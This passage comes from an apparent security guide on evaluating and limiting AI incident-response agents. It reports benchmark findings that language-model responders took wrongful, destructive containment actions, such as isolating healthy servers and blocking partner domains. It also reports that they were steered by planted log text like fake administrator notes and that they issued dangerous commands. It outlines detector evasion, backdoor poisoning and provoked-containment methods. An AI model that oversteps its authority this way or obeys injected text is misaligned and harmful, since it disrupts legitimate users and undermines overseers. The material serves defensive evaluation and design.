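Caps limit the damage from a mistake, but a site also has to find out how often its AI responder will make mistakes. Many published tests measure only diagnosis. For example, Jajodia and colleagues asked 11 language models 229 questions about training incidents, such as whether anyone had scanned the network and from which address. None of the questions required a model to decide what to disconnect.

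Suppose the 2:40 login really was by a thief, who has so far read only the researcher's email. An AI responder disables the account, isolates the research group's file server and blocks a partner university's domain. It has recognised the attack correctly, but isolating the server and blocking the domain are wrongful containment. A useful test therefore has to measure the software's effects on the rest of the network as well as whether it recognises attacks.

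### OpenSec: the right target and a wrong one

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put language models in charge of responding to simulated incidents. In each one, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to a second machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. The defending model has 15 steps. In each step, it can read logs, an email or an alert; isolate a machine; block a domain; reset a user's account; or submit a report. A program then compares the model's actions with a list of the right targets, so a model gets no credit for only writing that it would isolate a machine.

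A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 covers four models with 40 incidents each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 took at least one wrong containment action in 97% of incidents, DeepSeek 3.2 in 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72%. Barnes calls this the "false positive rate", but it is a share of incidents, so it can't be compared with a detector's false-positive rate.

Barnes's essay *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) gives later results for eight models. The original four did better this time, at 45% to 82.5%, but the reason is unclear. According to the essay, every model identified the real threat when it acted. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

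| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Share of the incidents where it acted that included a wrong action | Actions preceded by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% |
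| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most careful largely because they often did not act. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 incidents, and the attacker reached the final step in all 15. When Kimi K2.5 did act, it made a mistake more often than most of the other models.

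A smaller share of individual actions were wrong, because a model can take several in one incident. The essay defines blast radius as the number of wrong containment actions for each correct one. It ranges from 0.21 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.79 for Opus 4.6, so between 17% and 44% of the models' containment actions were wrong.

The last column is Barnes's evidence-before-action measure, the share of containment actions for which the model had first fetched trusted evidence about the target. The measure is meant to catch lucky guesses, so a model that isolates the right machine without having read a log that mentions it scores zero for that action. GPT-5.2 kept isolating the machine in the same position in each scenario and blocking harmless billing and personnel domains, which suggests it was acting more from habit than from investigation.

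Fetching evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on this measure and still took a wrong action in 92.5% of incidents. The measure doesn't show whether the evidence supported the action. It is more useful as a minimum requirement, which ordinary code could enforce by blocking the isolation of any machine the model hasn't looked up.

Every scenario also contained prompt injection. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions worked in at most 7.5% of incidents, but fake security notices and forged log entries worked in 15% to 45%. Barnes counts an injection as successful whenever the model uses planted text in a tool call. This definition appears to include a model that searched the logs for a planted domain only to check it, so some of these cases may have been harmless.

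The test has other limits. Every incident included a real attack, so the results don't show how often a model would act on harmless alerts, which make up most of what a campus detector produces. Barnes is the only author and tested no human analysts for comparison. The attacker was another language model following a fixed sequence. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the models' replies were limited to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words) and most models were not asked to reason at length, which may have hurt their performance.

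The sample is also small. With 40 incidents, an observed rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 60%. The essay describes only 20 test scenarios at the difficulty level used, while the paper describes 40. If the models ran each of 20 scenarios twice, the uncertainty is even larger.

The overall score is a poor guide for a buyer, because a model loses no points for missing an attack and the penalty for wrong actions is capped. GPT-5.2 had the highest score in the February paper despite its 97%. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but a newer model isn't always more careful. Sonnet 4.6 took wrong actions in twice as many incidents as Sonnet 4.5.

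### Faster action that stopped fewer attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares software with people, which OpenSec doesn't do. The test took place in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The scored period lasted a day and a half and included 73 attacks and 114 alerts. A language model labelled each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and stated its confidence.

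Canale then simulated three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert. Under the second, the software immediately isolated the affected account or machine if the model labeled the alert "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed alerts labeled "benign", and sent the rest to a person. The third raised the confidence needed for isolation to 0.95.

Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and took 76 reviews a day. The automatic policy at 0.8 had a median of 8.9 minutes and needed six reviews a day, but it contained only 17 attacks.

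The automatic policy contained fewer attacks because it could also close alerts. The detectors raised alerts for only 39 of the 73 attacks, so no policy could contain more than that. When Canale had two Gemini models sort the alerts, they wrongly closed every alert for 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks, and nobody looked at these attacks again. If each action came from one alert, the automatic policy closed about 54 of the 76 daily alerts without a person seeing them.

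A site doesn't have to grant both powers. The software could isolate on a "malicious" verdict and send everything else to a person. People would then review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76, and no attack would be dismissed because the model had called it benign. Canale didn't simulate this arrangement, but it seems a better starting point than the one that dismissed so many attacks.

The two medians also describe different groups of attacks, since each leaves out the attacks that its policy never contained. If uncontained attacks were counted as taking infinitely long to contain, the median over all 39 detected attacks would be somewhat longer than 28.7 minutes under human review. It would be infinite under the automatic policy, which contained fewer than half of them.

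Two of the 16 automatic actions a day were wrongful, for example when the software isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. The resulting precision of 87.5% depends on the company's attack rate, which was about 49 a day. At a site with the same harmless activity but only one attack a day, there would still be two wrongful actions a day, but the correct ones would fall from 14 to about 0.3, so only one action in eight would be right.

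Under the stricter threshold, actions fell to 14 a day and wrongful ones to 1.3. Over a day and a half, that is about three fewer actions, one of them wrongful, which is far too few to show that the threshold helps. Canale doesn't report how many attacks the stricter policy contained. The models' stated confidence was also a weak guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.25 for one Gemini model and 0.18 for the other. Always giving a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

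The simulation models the human reviewer only as a delay, drawn from a distribution based on working hours. Canale describes no fatigue or error rate. This favours human review, but reviewers would have to miss nearly half of the 32 attacks to contain as few as the software did. The delay is a bigger problem for a small site. A university with nobody on call at night would take hours to respond, and in that time the faster policy could be worth its errors.

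### Limiting what the model may decide

Canale also tested a fixed policy, written in ordinary code, that restricts which alerts the model can close. The detectors give each alert a risk score, and the model may close an alert only if its own confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, the policy reduced the number of attacks lost because the model wrongly closed alerts from 17 to 11, but false alerts reaching analysts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

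A fuller version worked much better. It sent the riskiest alerts directly to people instead of the model, and it combined evidence from linked accounts and machines, so that most attacks raised several alerts. Across three simulated companies, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. People would see 102 of these regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. Gemini 4 also reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It lost four attacks on three new simulated companies, so losing none in the first test was partly luck.

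These rules control which alerts the model may close. Canale recommends applying the same rules to automatic containment, and limiting it to actions that would affect few systems or users. However, the comparison of response policies did not include that combination.

An attacker can also try to get the model to close an alert by giving it a false explanation. Canale had a language model write such explanations in fields that an intruder controls, such as the name of a program, and try again after seeing each verdict. In one successful attempt, the name described a debugger as "authorized by sre team" for an urgent repair (SREs are the engineers who keep a service running). On a research network, an intruder might label an unauthorized computing job as a detector calibration.

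Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without an added story. With stories added, it closed 22% of the remaining 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, or 30% with the fixed policy in place. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the 24 attacks tried against it, or 8% with the policy. Plain instructions such as "classify as benign" hardly ever worked. In OpenSec, believable text also succeeded far more often than crude commands.

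The cover stories hid none of the seven attacks tested against the fuller version. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert remained that the attacker couldn't write to. The test covered only seven attacks, and real intruders rarely see the verdict on their last attempt. Still, several independent alerts for each attack seem to protect a site better than asking the model to be suspicious.

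### Defenders on a cyber range

A cyber range is a network of virtual machines running real software, where people can stage attacks safely. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran 134 two-hour attacks on a range with 37 machines. In some runs, simulated employees sent email and opened files. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, but had no command to undo either action.

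Two of the defenders used reinforcement learning, which means they had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Another followed a fixed rule and acted on every alert that matched an attack step. A fourth did nothing. Five people with experience in log analysis also took the test. Each defender accumulated costs for machines the attacker controlled and for machines it had disabled itself. These are the average costs with simulated employees present:

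| Defender | Attacker that explores widely | Attacker that takes a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |
| No defence | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Learned, with false alarms in training | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, without false alarms in training | 14,270 | 13,205 |

Against the direct attacker, every automatic defender did more harm than the attack would have done by itself. The fixed rule reduced the harm from the attack from 2,883 to 1,479, but added 8,046 by disabling machines. These totals depend on how the scoring weighs availability against secrecy. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that the attack would have to do roughly 30% more harm before any of the automatic defenders was worth using against this attacker.

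False alarms explain much of the difference. Adding 1% of false and missed alarms to the training more than halved the learned defender's cost against the direct attacker. Removing employees from the network also cut the fixed rule's cost, from 9,525 to 4,721, so a demonstration on a quiet network can make a product look twice as good as it will be on a busy one.

The human participants did best mainly because they ignored false alerts, but only two of them faced the wide-ranging attacker and only three faced the direct one. They also watched a single small network for two hours, which is easier than a night shift in a real security operations center.

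Learned defenders can also perform worse outside the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which success fell as low as 66% when defenders moved from an abstract simulation to real software on virtual machines. A buyer should check what a developer means by an "operational network", because in *FOE-Dreamer* the term means a test environment with no real users or attackers.

Incomplete containment is another risk. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models on ten cyber ranges built from compromised cloud machines. The models reliably found the problems flagged in alerts, but struggled to look for others and to clean up completely. Such a responder might remove the malware named in an alert but miss an extra account that lets the intruder back in.

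### A vendor's own figures

Product tests are useful when they report how the software handles harmless alerts as well as attacks. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigation agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 cases derived from 129 patterns in past incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms.

The second figure matters more for automatic action. With the example laboratory's daily alerts, the agent would pass on nearly all nine true alerts and about 266 of the 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 3%. This might still help analysts by shortening their queue, but it would be far too imprecise to justify isolating a server. The test wasn't independent, since Begimher and colleagues work for Amazon, and the agent only investigated alerts and did not carry out containment.

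### A trial in four stages

A site still needs its own trial, since none of these tests used its instruments, users or alerts. The first stage is to replay local logs, including those from maintenance periods and the busiest days of an experiment. The site should fix the model version and thresholds before looking at the results. It should also run each incident several times, because a model's decision can change between runs. Gemini 4 kept one of Canale's attack alerts in the main test but closed the same alert when asked again.

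The replay should also contain attacks that the vendor hasn't seen. Canale's detectors found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune their rules, but only 17% of other types. A security team can write a few new attacks itself, or ask another university to write them.

In the second stage, the software recommends responses to live alerts but doesn't carry them out. Analysts record their own decision before they see the software's, because otherwise they may simply agree with it. This stage reveals problems that may not show up in old logs, such as evidence that arrives too late.

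The third stage allows one reversible action on a small group of machines, such as isolating the laptops of IT staff and volunteers. At first the software should act only when someone is available to reconnect the laptops. Staff should also isolate some on purpose and time the recovery, since a command that worked in the vendor's demonstration may fail on the site's own switches. After that, the software can be allowed to act at night as well.

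In the last stage, the AI responder gains authority for one action and one type of machine at a time, because a good record on laptops is little evidence of how it will perform on servers.

| Stage | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of local logs | Precision clears the cost threshold for the action, and no proposal touches an excluded machine | Repeated runs of one incident choose different targets |
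| Recommendations only | Enough checked proposals are right, including at night and during maintenance | The software dismisses a staged attack or obeys text planted in a log |
| Reversible actions on a few machines | Staff restore every machine within the agreed time | An action reaches a machine outside the group, or an undo command fails |
| Wider authority | Each new action and machine type has passed the earlier stages | Wrongful actions exceed the agreed limit, or the model changes |

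The limit in the last row should allow for chance. A site that accepts a 5% error rate should expect about five wrongful actions in 100, and ten or more less than 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable point to withdraw the authority. One action against an excluded controller should be enough to stop everything.

A model should go through replay again after any change, even one the developer calls an improvement. Canale further trained a small model by rewarding correct verdicts. In all six training runs, the share of alerts about unfamiliar attacks that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%.

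### How many error-free actions are enough

Suppose the software's true error rate is e. If its actions are independent, the chance that n actions in a row are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below e, the site needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

To show with 95% confidence that an AI responder's error rate is below 1%, a site needs 299 actions without a mistake. It needs 59 to show a rate below 5% and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%. If the responder makes one mistake, the site needs 473 actions in total to show a rate below 1%. An action counts as correct only if someone has checked it.

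The target error rate depends on the probability required to justify an action. Acting on the slowly restored server required a probability of 71%, so the error rate must be below 29%, and nine correct actions in a row are enough to show that. Stopping a day of observing at ALMA required 93%, so the error rate must be below 7%, which takes 42 correct actions in a row to show. These are minimum figures, and nine correct actions provide very little evidence about rare mistakes, such as confusing two servers with similar names.

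The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the results are independent. If 300 actions came in 30 batches of ten, and the software was always right or wrong about a whole batch, the site has only 30 independent results and can claim only that the error rate is below about 10%. The trial should therefore count separate causes, not individual actions, and include causes from different weeks and departments.

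Software can also get a perfect record by hardly ever acting, as Sonnet 4.5 did in 15 of its incidents. The same formula works for missed attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the software acts on more than 90% of one kind of attack, the site has to stage 29 varied examples and see it act on every one.

Berkeley Lab cuts off 3 to 10 of its own machines a day, so it could finish a 300-action trial in one to three months. A college that isolates two machines a week would need almost three years, and its vendor would probably replace the model before then. The college could pool its results with other sites that run the same version, or keep requiring approval before the AI isolates a machine.

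## Attackers who evade the detector or provoke false alarms

A trial measures how often an AI responder is wrong under set conditions, which attackers can change. They can make an attack look harmless, or gradually change what the detector learns to treat as normal. They can also trigger the responder to act against a legitimate user or machine. If the responder uses a language model, they can plant text in logs or emails to steer it.

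### Making an attack look harmless

Evasion means changing an attack so that the detector classifies it as harmless. A network detector usually reduces each connection to a list of numbers, called features, such as duration and average packet size. Many evasion studies alter these numbers in recorded attacks until the detector classifies the attacks as harmless, then report the success rate.

On a real network, an attacker can change a detector's input features only by changing the packets from which the detector calculates them. Suppose a detector associates password guessing with connections that last two seconds. A researcher can change the 2 to 60 in a dataset with one edit, but an attacker has to hold each connection open for a minute. If they make one guess per connection and open one connection at a time, this cuts their rate from 30 guesses a minute to one. It also changes other features,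 such as the packet rate, and the server may close an idle connection before the minute is up. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that difficulties like these make evasion much harder in practice than in the laboratory.

Unrestricted edits to a detector's input features mostly produce values that describe harmless or impossible traffic, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of such attacks. Adding restrictions helps, but *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) cites one restricted attack in which 25% of the altered samples still didn't resemble valid traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) still alters features, and acknowledges that a real attacker might be unable to produce the altered values.

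*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that alters attack packets to evade detection. The program learned the usual sizes and spacing of packets from recordings of harmless traffic, then adjusted attack traffic to resemble it. During training, it was penalized for changes that would stop the attack from working. The only information it needed about the detector was whether traffic got through. It succeeded more than 96% of the time against six detectors in 80 scenarios.

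This is good evidence that evasion can be practical against detectors that examine only packet sizes and timing, as these six did. A detector on a Science DMZ has a similar weakness once it stops analysing the contents of a very large flow. Automatic blocking also gives the attacker the feedback this method requires, because a blocked connection shows which version of the attack the detector caught. A site can treat a series of blocked variants as evidence of an attack, although an attacker with many addresses can spread the attempts among them.

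Another method, which needs no feedback, exploits the fixed time windows in which detectors for industrial equipment often count packets. If a rule fires at more than 100 packets in ten seconds, an attacker can avoid triggering it with a burst of 120 by shifting 30 of them into the next window, which leaves counts of 90 and 30. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested this method on two industrial datasets. The method reduced detection of attacks with enough packets to redistribute, but hardly affected detection of the others.

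The best protection against both methods is evidence from a separate source. For example, changing the timing of packets doesn't remove failed logins from a server's own records. This protection requires collecting and combining more records, which is difficult for instrument computers where the security team can't install anything.

### Changing what the detector learns as normal

Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a detector learns. Research sites have good reason to retrain their detectors often, because new instruments and visitors keep changing what is normal. One precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alert. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) explains that an attacker must then corrupt the data gradually, because abrupt changes are excluded.

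Suppose a detector has learned that cooling water is normally at 20°C and alerts when a reading differs by more than 2°C. An intruder who can falsify the sensor reports 21.5°C, which raises no alert. If the detector retrains entirely on the new readings, 21.5°C becomes normal, and after four such rounds it treats 26°C as normal. Averaging the old baseline with the new readings halves each step, so the intruder needs eight rounds. If the detector also compared each reading with the original 20°C, it would raise an alert in the second round, but it would also raise alerts that somebody would have to check when the water warms up in summer.

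The original training data may also contain attacks. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal data from a water-treatment testbed, then repeated the training with attack records mixed in. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the detection rate. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 of three detectors from about 0.85–0.88 to 0.3–0.4. The F1 of the neural network that scored best on clean data fell from 0.88 to 0.44.

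Four simpler detectors never lost more than 0.07, but even with clean training data they missed 29% to 42% of attacks, compared with 20% for the neural network. Ozbek and colleagues supplied the attack records themselves, so the test doesn't show how easily an intruder could insert them.

A site can also contaminate its own training data by accident. Espionage intruders often stay unnoticed for months, so if a site trains a detector to treat its last three months of traffic as normal, that data may include an intruder's traffic from every day.

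Much smaller amounts of bad data can create a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model classify traffic as the attacker chooses. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted one by poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. The model performed almost normally on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. Their remedy is to compare the model's behaviour with a baseline model's, then clean the data or remove the affected parts of the model.

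Restoring last month's model may not be enough to undo poisoning. Some detectors store old examples and reuse them at each update, and *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that corruption of these examples carries forward into later updates. The site should therefore keep dated copies of the training data as well as the model. It should also exclude data from machines under investigation and test each new version on a fixed set of staged attacks before using it. These checks take staff time and delay updates, so a new instrument will cause false alarms for longer.

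### Turning containment against the site

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a laboratory may not need to break in. Suppose the AI responder disables any account that receives 50 failed logins in an hour. Anyone who knows a researcher's username can then lock the researcher out by entering 50 wrong passwords. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* lists using automatic containment to deny service among the attacker's goals.

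Setting off alerts is often easy. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe how an outsider can do it with failed logins, password resets or requests for pages that don't exist. In their test systems, more than 100 web errors in a minute triggered an alert.

Spoofing lets an attacker choose who gets blocked, for example by putting a research collaborator's address on a scanning packet. Minnesota prevents most of this by relying on established connections, which delays blocking slightly.

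That precaution doesn't help with shared addresses, because the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. An attacker who scans the laboratory from a partner university's guest network may get everyone behind the same public address blocked. Liu and colleagues mention this danger as a reason some detectors drop only the suspicious packets by default. This does less harm to bystanders but leaves the attacker free to try something else. Making blocks expire automatically limits the disruption only if the attacker doesn't repeat the scan.

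Provoked alerts also undermine the calculation that justified automatic action. Suppose that 90 of a responder's last 100 server isolations were correct, which is above the 71% required for the slowly restored transfer server. An attacker then provokes 100 alerts about healthy servers. If the responder acts on these as well, only 90 of 200 isolations are correct, or 45%. The earlier figure was accurate, but it applies only when nobody is producing false alarms on purpose. A sudden rise in one type of alert is therefore a good reason to suspend automatic action on that type and page someone.

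A more lasting defence is to require evidence that an outsider can't easily produce. Before isolating a server that has received hostile requests, the responder should have to find a sign of compromise on the server itself, such as a changed login program. This makes false alarms much harder to provoke, but a real intruder may do some damage before the sign appears.

Caps on automatic isolation limit how much an attacker can disrupt, but an attacker can also exhaust them on purpose. If the responder may isolate at most 20 machines, an attacker who provokes 20 false isolations leaves it unable to contain the real attack that follows. When the cap is reached, staff should treat the isolations as a possible diversion. They might also reserve some of the 20 for alerts with the strongest evidence.

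### Steering a language model through logs and emails

Logs record the username typed in a failed login and the address requested from a web server. Attackers choose both, so they can write a sentence into either. A language model reading the log receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the site's own instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep logged text and instructions apart "instruction boundary collapse".

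Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to judge them. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but a note falsely attributed to the security team's administrator did so for 68% of attacks. Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted reduced this to 15%.

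Restricting the model to a few fixed labels was less effective, and the false note still succeeded for 33% of attacks. Fixed labels can't prevent a wrong verdict if "harmless" is one of them. Averaged over all injection types and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest one.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence in place, text imitating the end of the log and a final verdict distorted 96% of them. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely called it harmless outright. A program that searches the summaries for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of these distortions, and so might an analyst who reads only the summaries.

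Pasquini and colleagues planted false explanations of a fault, each with a harmful "fix", such as going back to a software version with known security holes. Agents using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials. Ten standard injection phrases all failed when compared on one of the easiest configurations to attack. Barnes and Canale also found that believable text worked better than crude commands. The agents sometimes added correct details about the system to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to a person.

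Newer models can resist better, but they differ widely. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models logs containing planted commands and intercepted whatever they tried to run. Llama 3.3 70B issued the exact planted command in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. However, Sonnet issued other commands that the test classed as dangerous in 19.4% of trials, but in none with harmless logs. Noticing an injection doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted text in 80% of trials and issued a dangerous command in 15.6%.

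Pasquini and colleagues propose removing user-supplied text from the logs before the model reads them, and report that this blocked their attacks without making the agents perform worse. Their agents were diagnosing faults, which rarely requires such text. In security work, it can be the main evidence, because an intruder's hostile request often identifies the attack. A SOC could have ordinary code examine the original text and pass only its findings to the model, but the model would then miss anything the code wasn't written to find.

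### A closed list of actions and a filter

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation* combines a filter for planted instructions with a fixed list of permitted actions. The model can only block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the site has prepared. It also supplies an argument, such as the address to block, and ordinary code checks the argument's format.

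The filter is a separate call to a language model that decides whether a log entry only describes an attack or contains instructions. The study tested it on 200 log entries with planted text and 1,000 ordinary ones. The system detected 189 of the 200 planted entries (94.5%) with the filter, compared with 50 (25.0%) for the model without it. With the filter, the system also wrongly blocked one ordinary entry, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

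The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, the example laboratory's 1,009 daily alerts would take about four hours to process. This is manageable for a SOC, but 14 seconds is too long to delay every login.

The 94.5% figure comes from a test using planted text from three public collections of prompts for making chatbots misbehave, which the researchers wrapped in the format of a log. Some entries were also disguised, for example with encoded text or look-alike letters. The test therefore shows that the filter recognises general misuse of a chatbot inside a log entry, but it provides little evidence about whether the filter would catch a calm, plausible note saying that a scan was authorised or that a healthy server needs isolating. Shah tested three other filters on planted text that resembled routine maintenance advice, and none caught more than one of 32 examples.

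Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5.5% chance of passing the filter, there is a 43% chance that at least one of ten attempts will get through. The ordinary entries came from a general collection of system logs. Alerts about failed attacks contain much more hostile text than those entries, so the filter might wrongly block the alerts more often.

When the filter blocks an entry, the main model never receives it. If the site then drops the entry, an intruder could hide an attack by getting an obvious prompt injection into the entry that records it. Blocked entries should therefore go straight to an analyst.

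The study also ran 54 staged alerts through the whole system, with every action waiting for approval. The model proposed 41 actions, and none ran. For password guessing, all 36 proposed blocks had the right target. One proposal to stop a process had the wrong target, but the format check would have rejected it. For alerts about a stolen account, the model four times proposed blocking the thief's address but never proposed disabling the account. The study counts this as contained because blocking an address is a permitted action, but the thief could log in again from another address.

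The format check can reject an address with a missing digit, but it would accept a partner university's address because the format is valid. To stop attackers from provoking containment, the code also has to compare the target with a list of protected assets and with evidence that the model didn't supply. The site should also remove file deletion from the list of permitted actions, since quarantining a file serves the same purpose and staff can reverse it.

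### Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement

| Defence | What it counters | Cost | If the model is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence before action | Evasion, provoked containment, planted text | Slower action, more records to collect | Works if ordinary code checks evidence that the attacker can't write |
| Protected assets | Provoked containment, planted text | An intruder on a protected machine avoids automatic containment | Works |
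| Narrow permissions | Planted text, provoked containment | More actions wait for a person | Works |
| Rate limits | Provoked containment, planted text | A fast attack can outrun them, and an attacker can use them up | Limits the number of mistakes |
| Retraining controls | Poisoning | Slower updates, more false alarms after real changes | Little immediate help, but staff can restore an older model |
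| Filter for planted text | Planted text | Delay, some wrongly blocked entries | Doesn't help once text has passed the filter |

Suppose planted text causes the model to misclassify a healthy file server as infected and request its isolation. If the model's credentials allow it to isolate only laptops, the request fails. It also fails if the server is on the protected list, or if ordinary code finds no sign of infection in data from the server itself. As with the caps, the responder must not be able to change these controls.

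None of these restrictions on the responder's actions helps when planted text convinces the model that a real attack is harmless, because the responder then does nothing. The site needs a way to respond that doesn't depend on the model. Fixed rules can contain the few kinds of attack for which the evidence is very strong, and analysts can receive every serious alert however the model classifies it. This reduces the time the model saves, because people have to read alerts that it would have correctly closed.

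## Human approval that can change the outcome

Several of the safeguards described so far require a person to approve an action. Approval protects the site only if that person refuses the wrong actions. An analyst who approves everything delays the containment of real attacks without preventing any wrongful containment.

### How often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The best direct test on security analysts is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's triage agent, with a notice that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not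 malicious" ones were correct.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono faked two in each queue. The agent appeared to have judged one real attack harmless and one harmless email malicious. Of the analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those without AI. Of those who saw the false "malicious" verdict, 54% judged the harmless email malicious, compared with 48% of those without AI.

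Bono takes the second result as a sign that analysts don't automatically accept malicious verdicts. The six-percentage-point difference isn't statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point reduction to a 25-point increase. About half the analysts got these emails wrong with or without AI. Someone who approves an isolation is also checking a "malicious" verdict, and the same kind of error would let a wrongful containment through.

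For the slowly restored transfer server, a wrongful isolation costs $50,000 and waiting for a reviewer costs $20,000 if the attack is real. If half the alerts are real, a perfect reviewer saves an average of $25,000 per alert and the delay costs $10,000, for a net gain of $15,000. A reviewer who approves 54% of the wrongful isolations saves only $11,500, so the net gain falls to $1,500. The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" ones. If each of those rejections allowed another $25,000 in damage, the remaining gain would disappear.

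It is easier to judge an email quickly than a server. The analysts seem to have spent about two minutes on each email, and their pay depended partly on speed. Microsoft was also testing its own product. The 54% figure is therefore a poor estimate for server isolations, but it is a good reason for a site to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

Studies in other fields mostly find weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on an easy item, an estimated 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This isn't comparable with Bono's 46%, because the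 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and a wrong "harmless" verdict still nearly tripled their misses. None of these experiments tested whether analysts would approve disconnecting a working machine, so the size of the effect on that decision is unknown.

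### What practitioners worry about

Interviews can reveal habits that form too slowly for a short experiment to detect. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasting 79 minutes on average. Seven participants were analysts, nine were security engineers, three tested defences by attacking them, and six were managers or security chiefs. Each participant proposed uses for language models and placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow, argued against it, and rated five risks. Two researchers coded every interview separately and then resolved any disagreements.

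Almost every participant gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. One SOC manager expected staff to get used to a model that works well until "they skip the review, because it's easier", and then to keep skipping it. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always check a model's output. Participants also thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with software.

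The analyst who considered automated actions too risky works for a company that monitors other organisations' networks, while the one who feared delay more works in-house and has over 20 years' experience. An outside provider's mistake affects a paying customer, which might explain some of the difference, but two people are far too few to tell. The security chiefs favoured automation because of the number of alerts. One of them, at an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to triage logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time between them.

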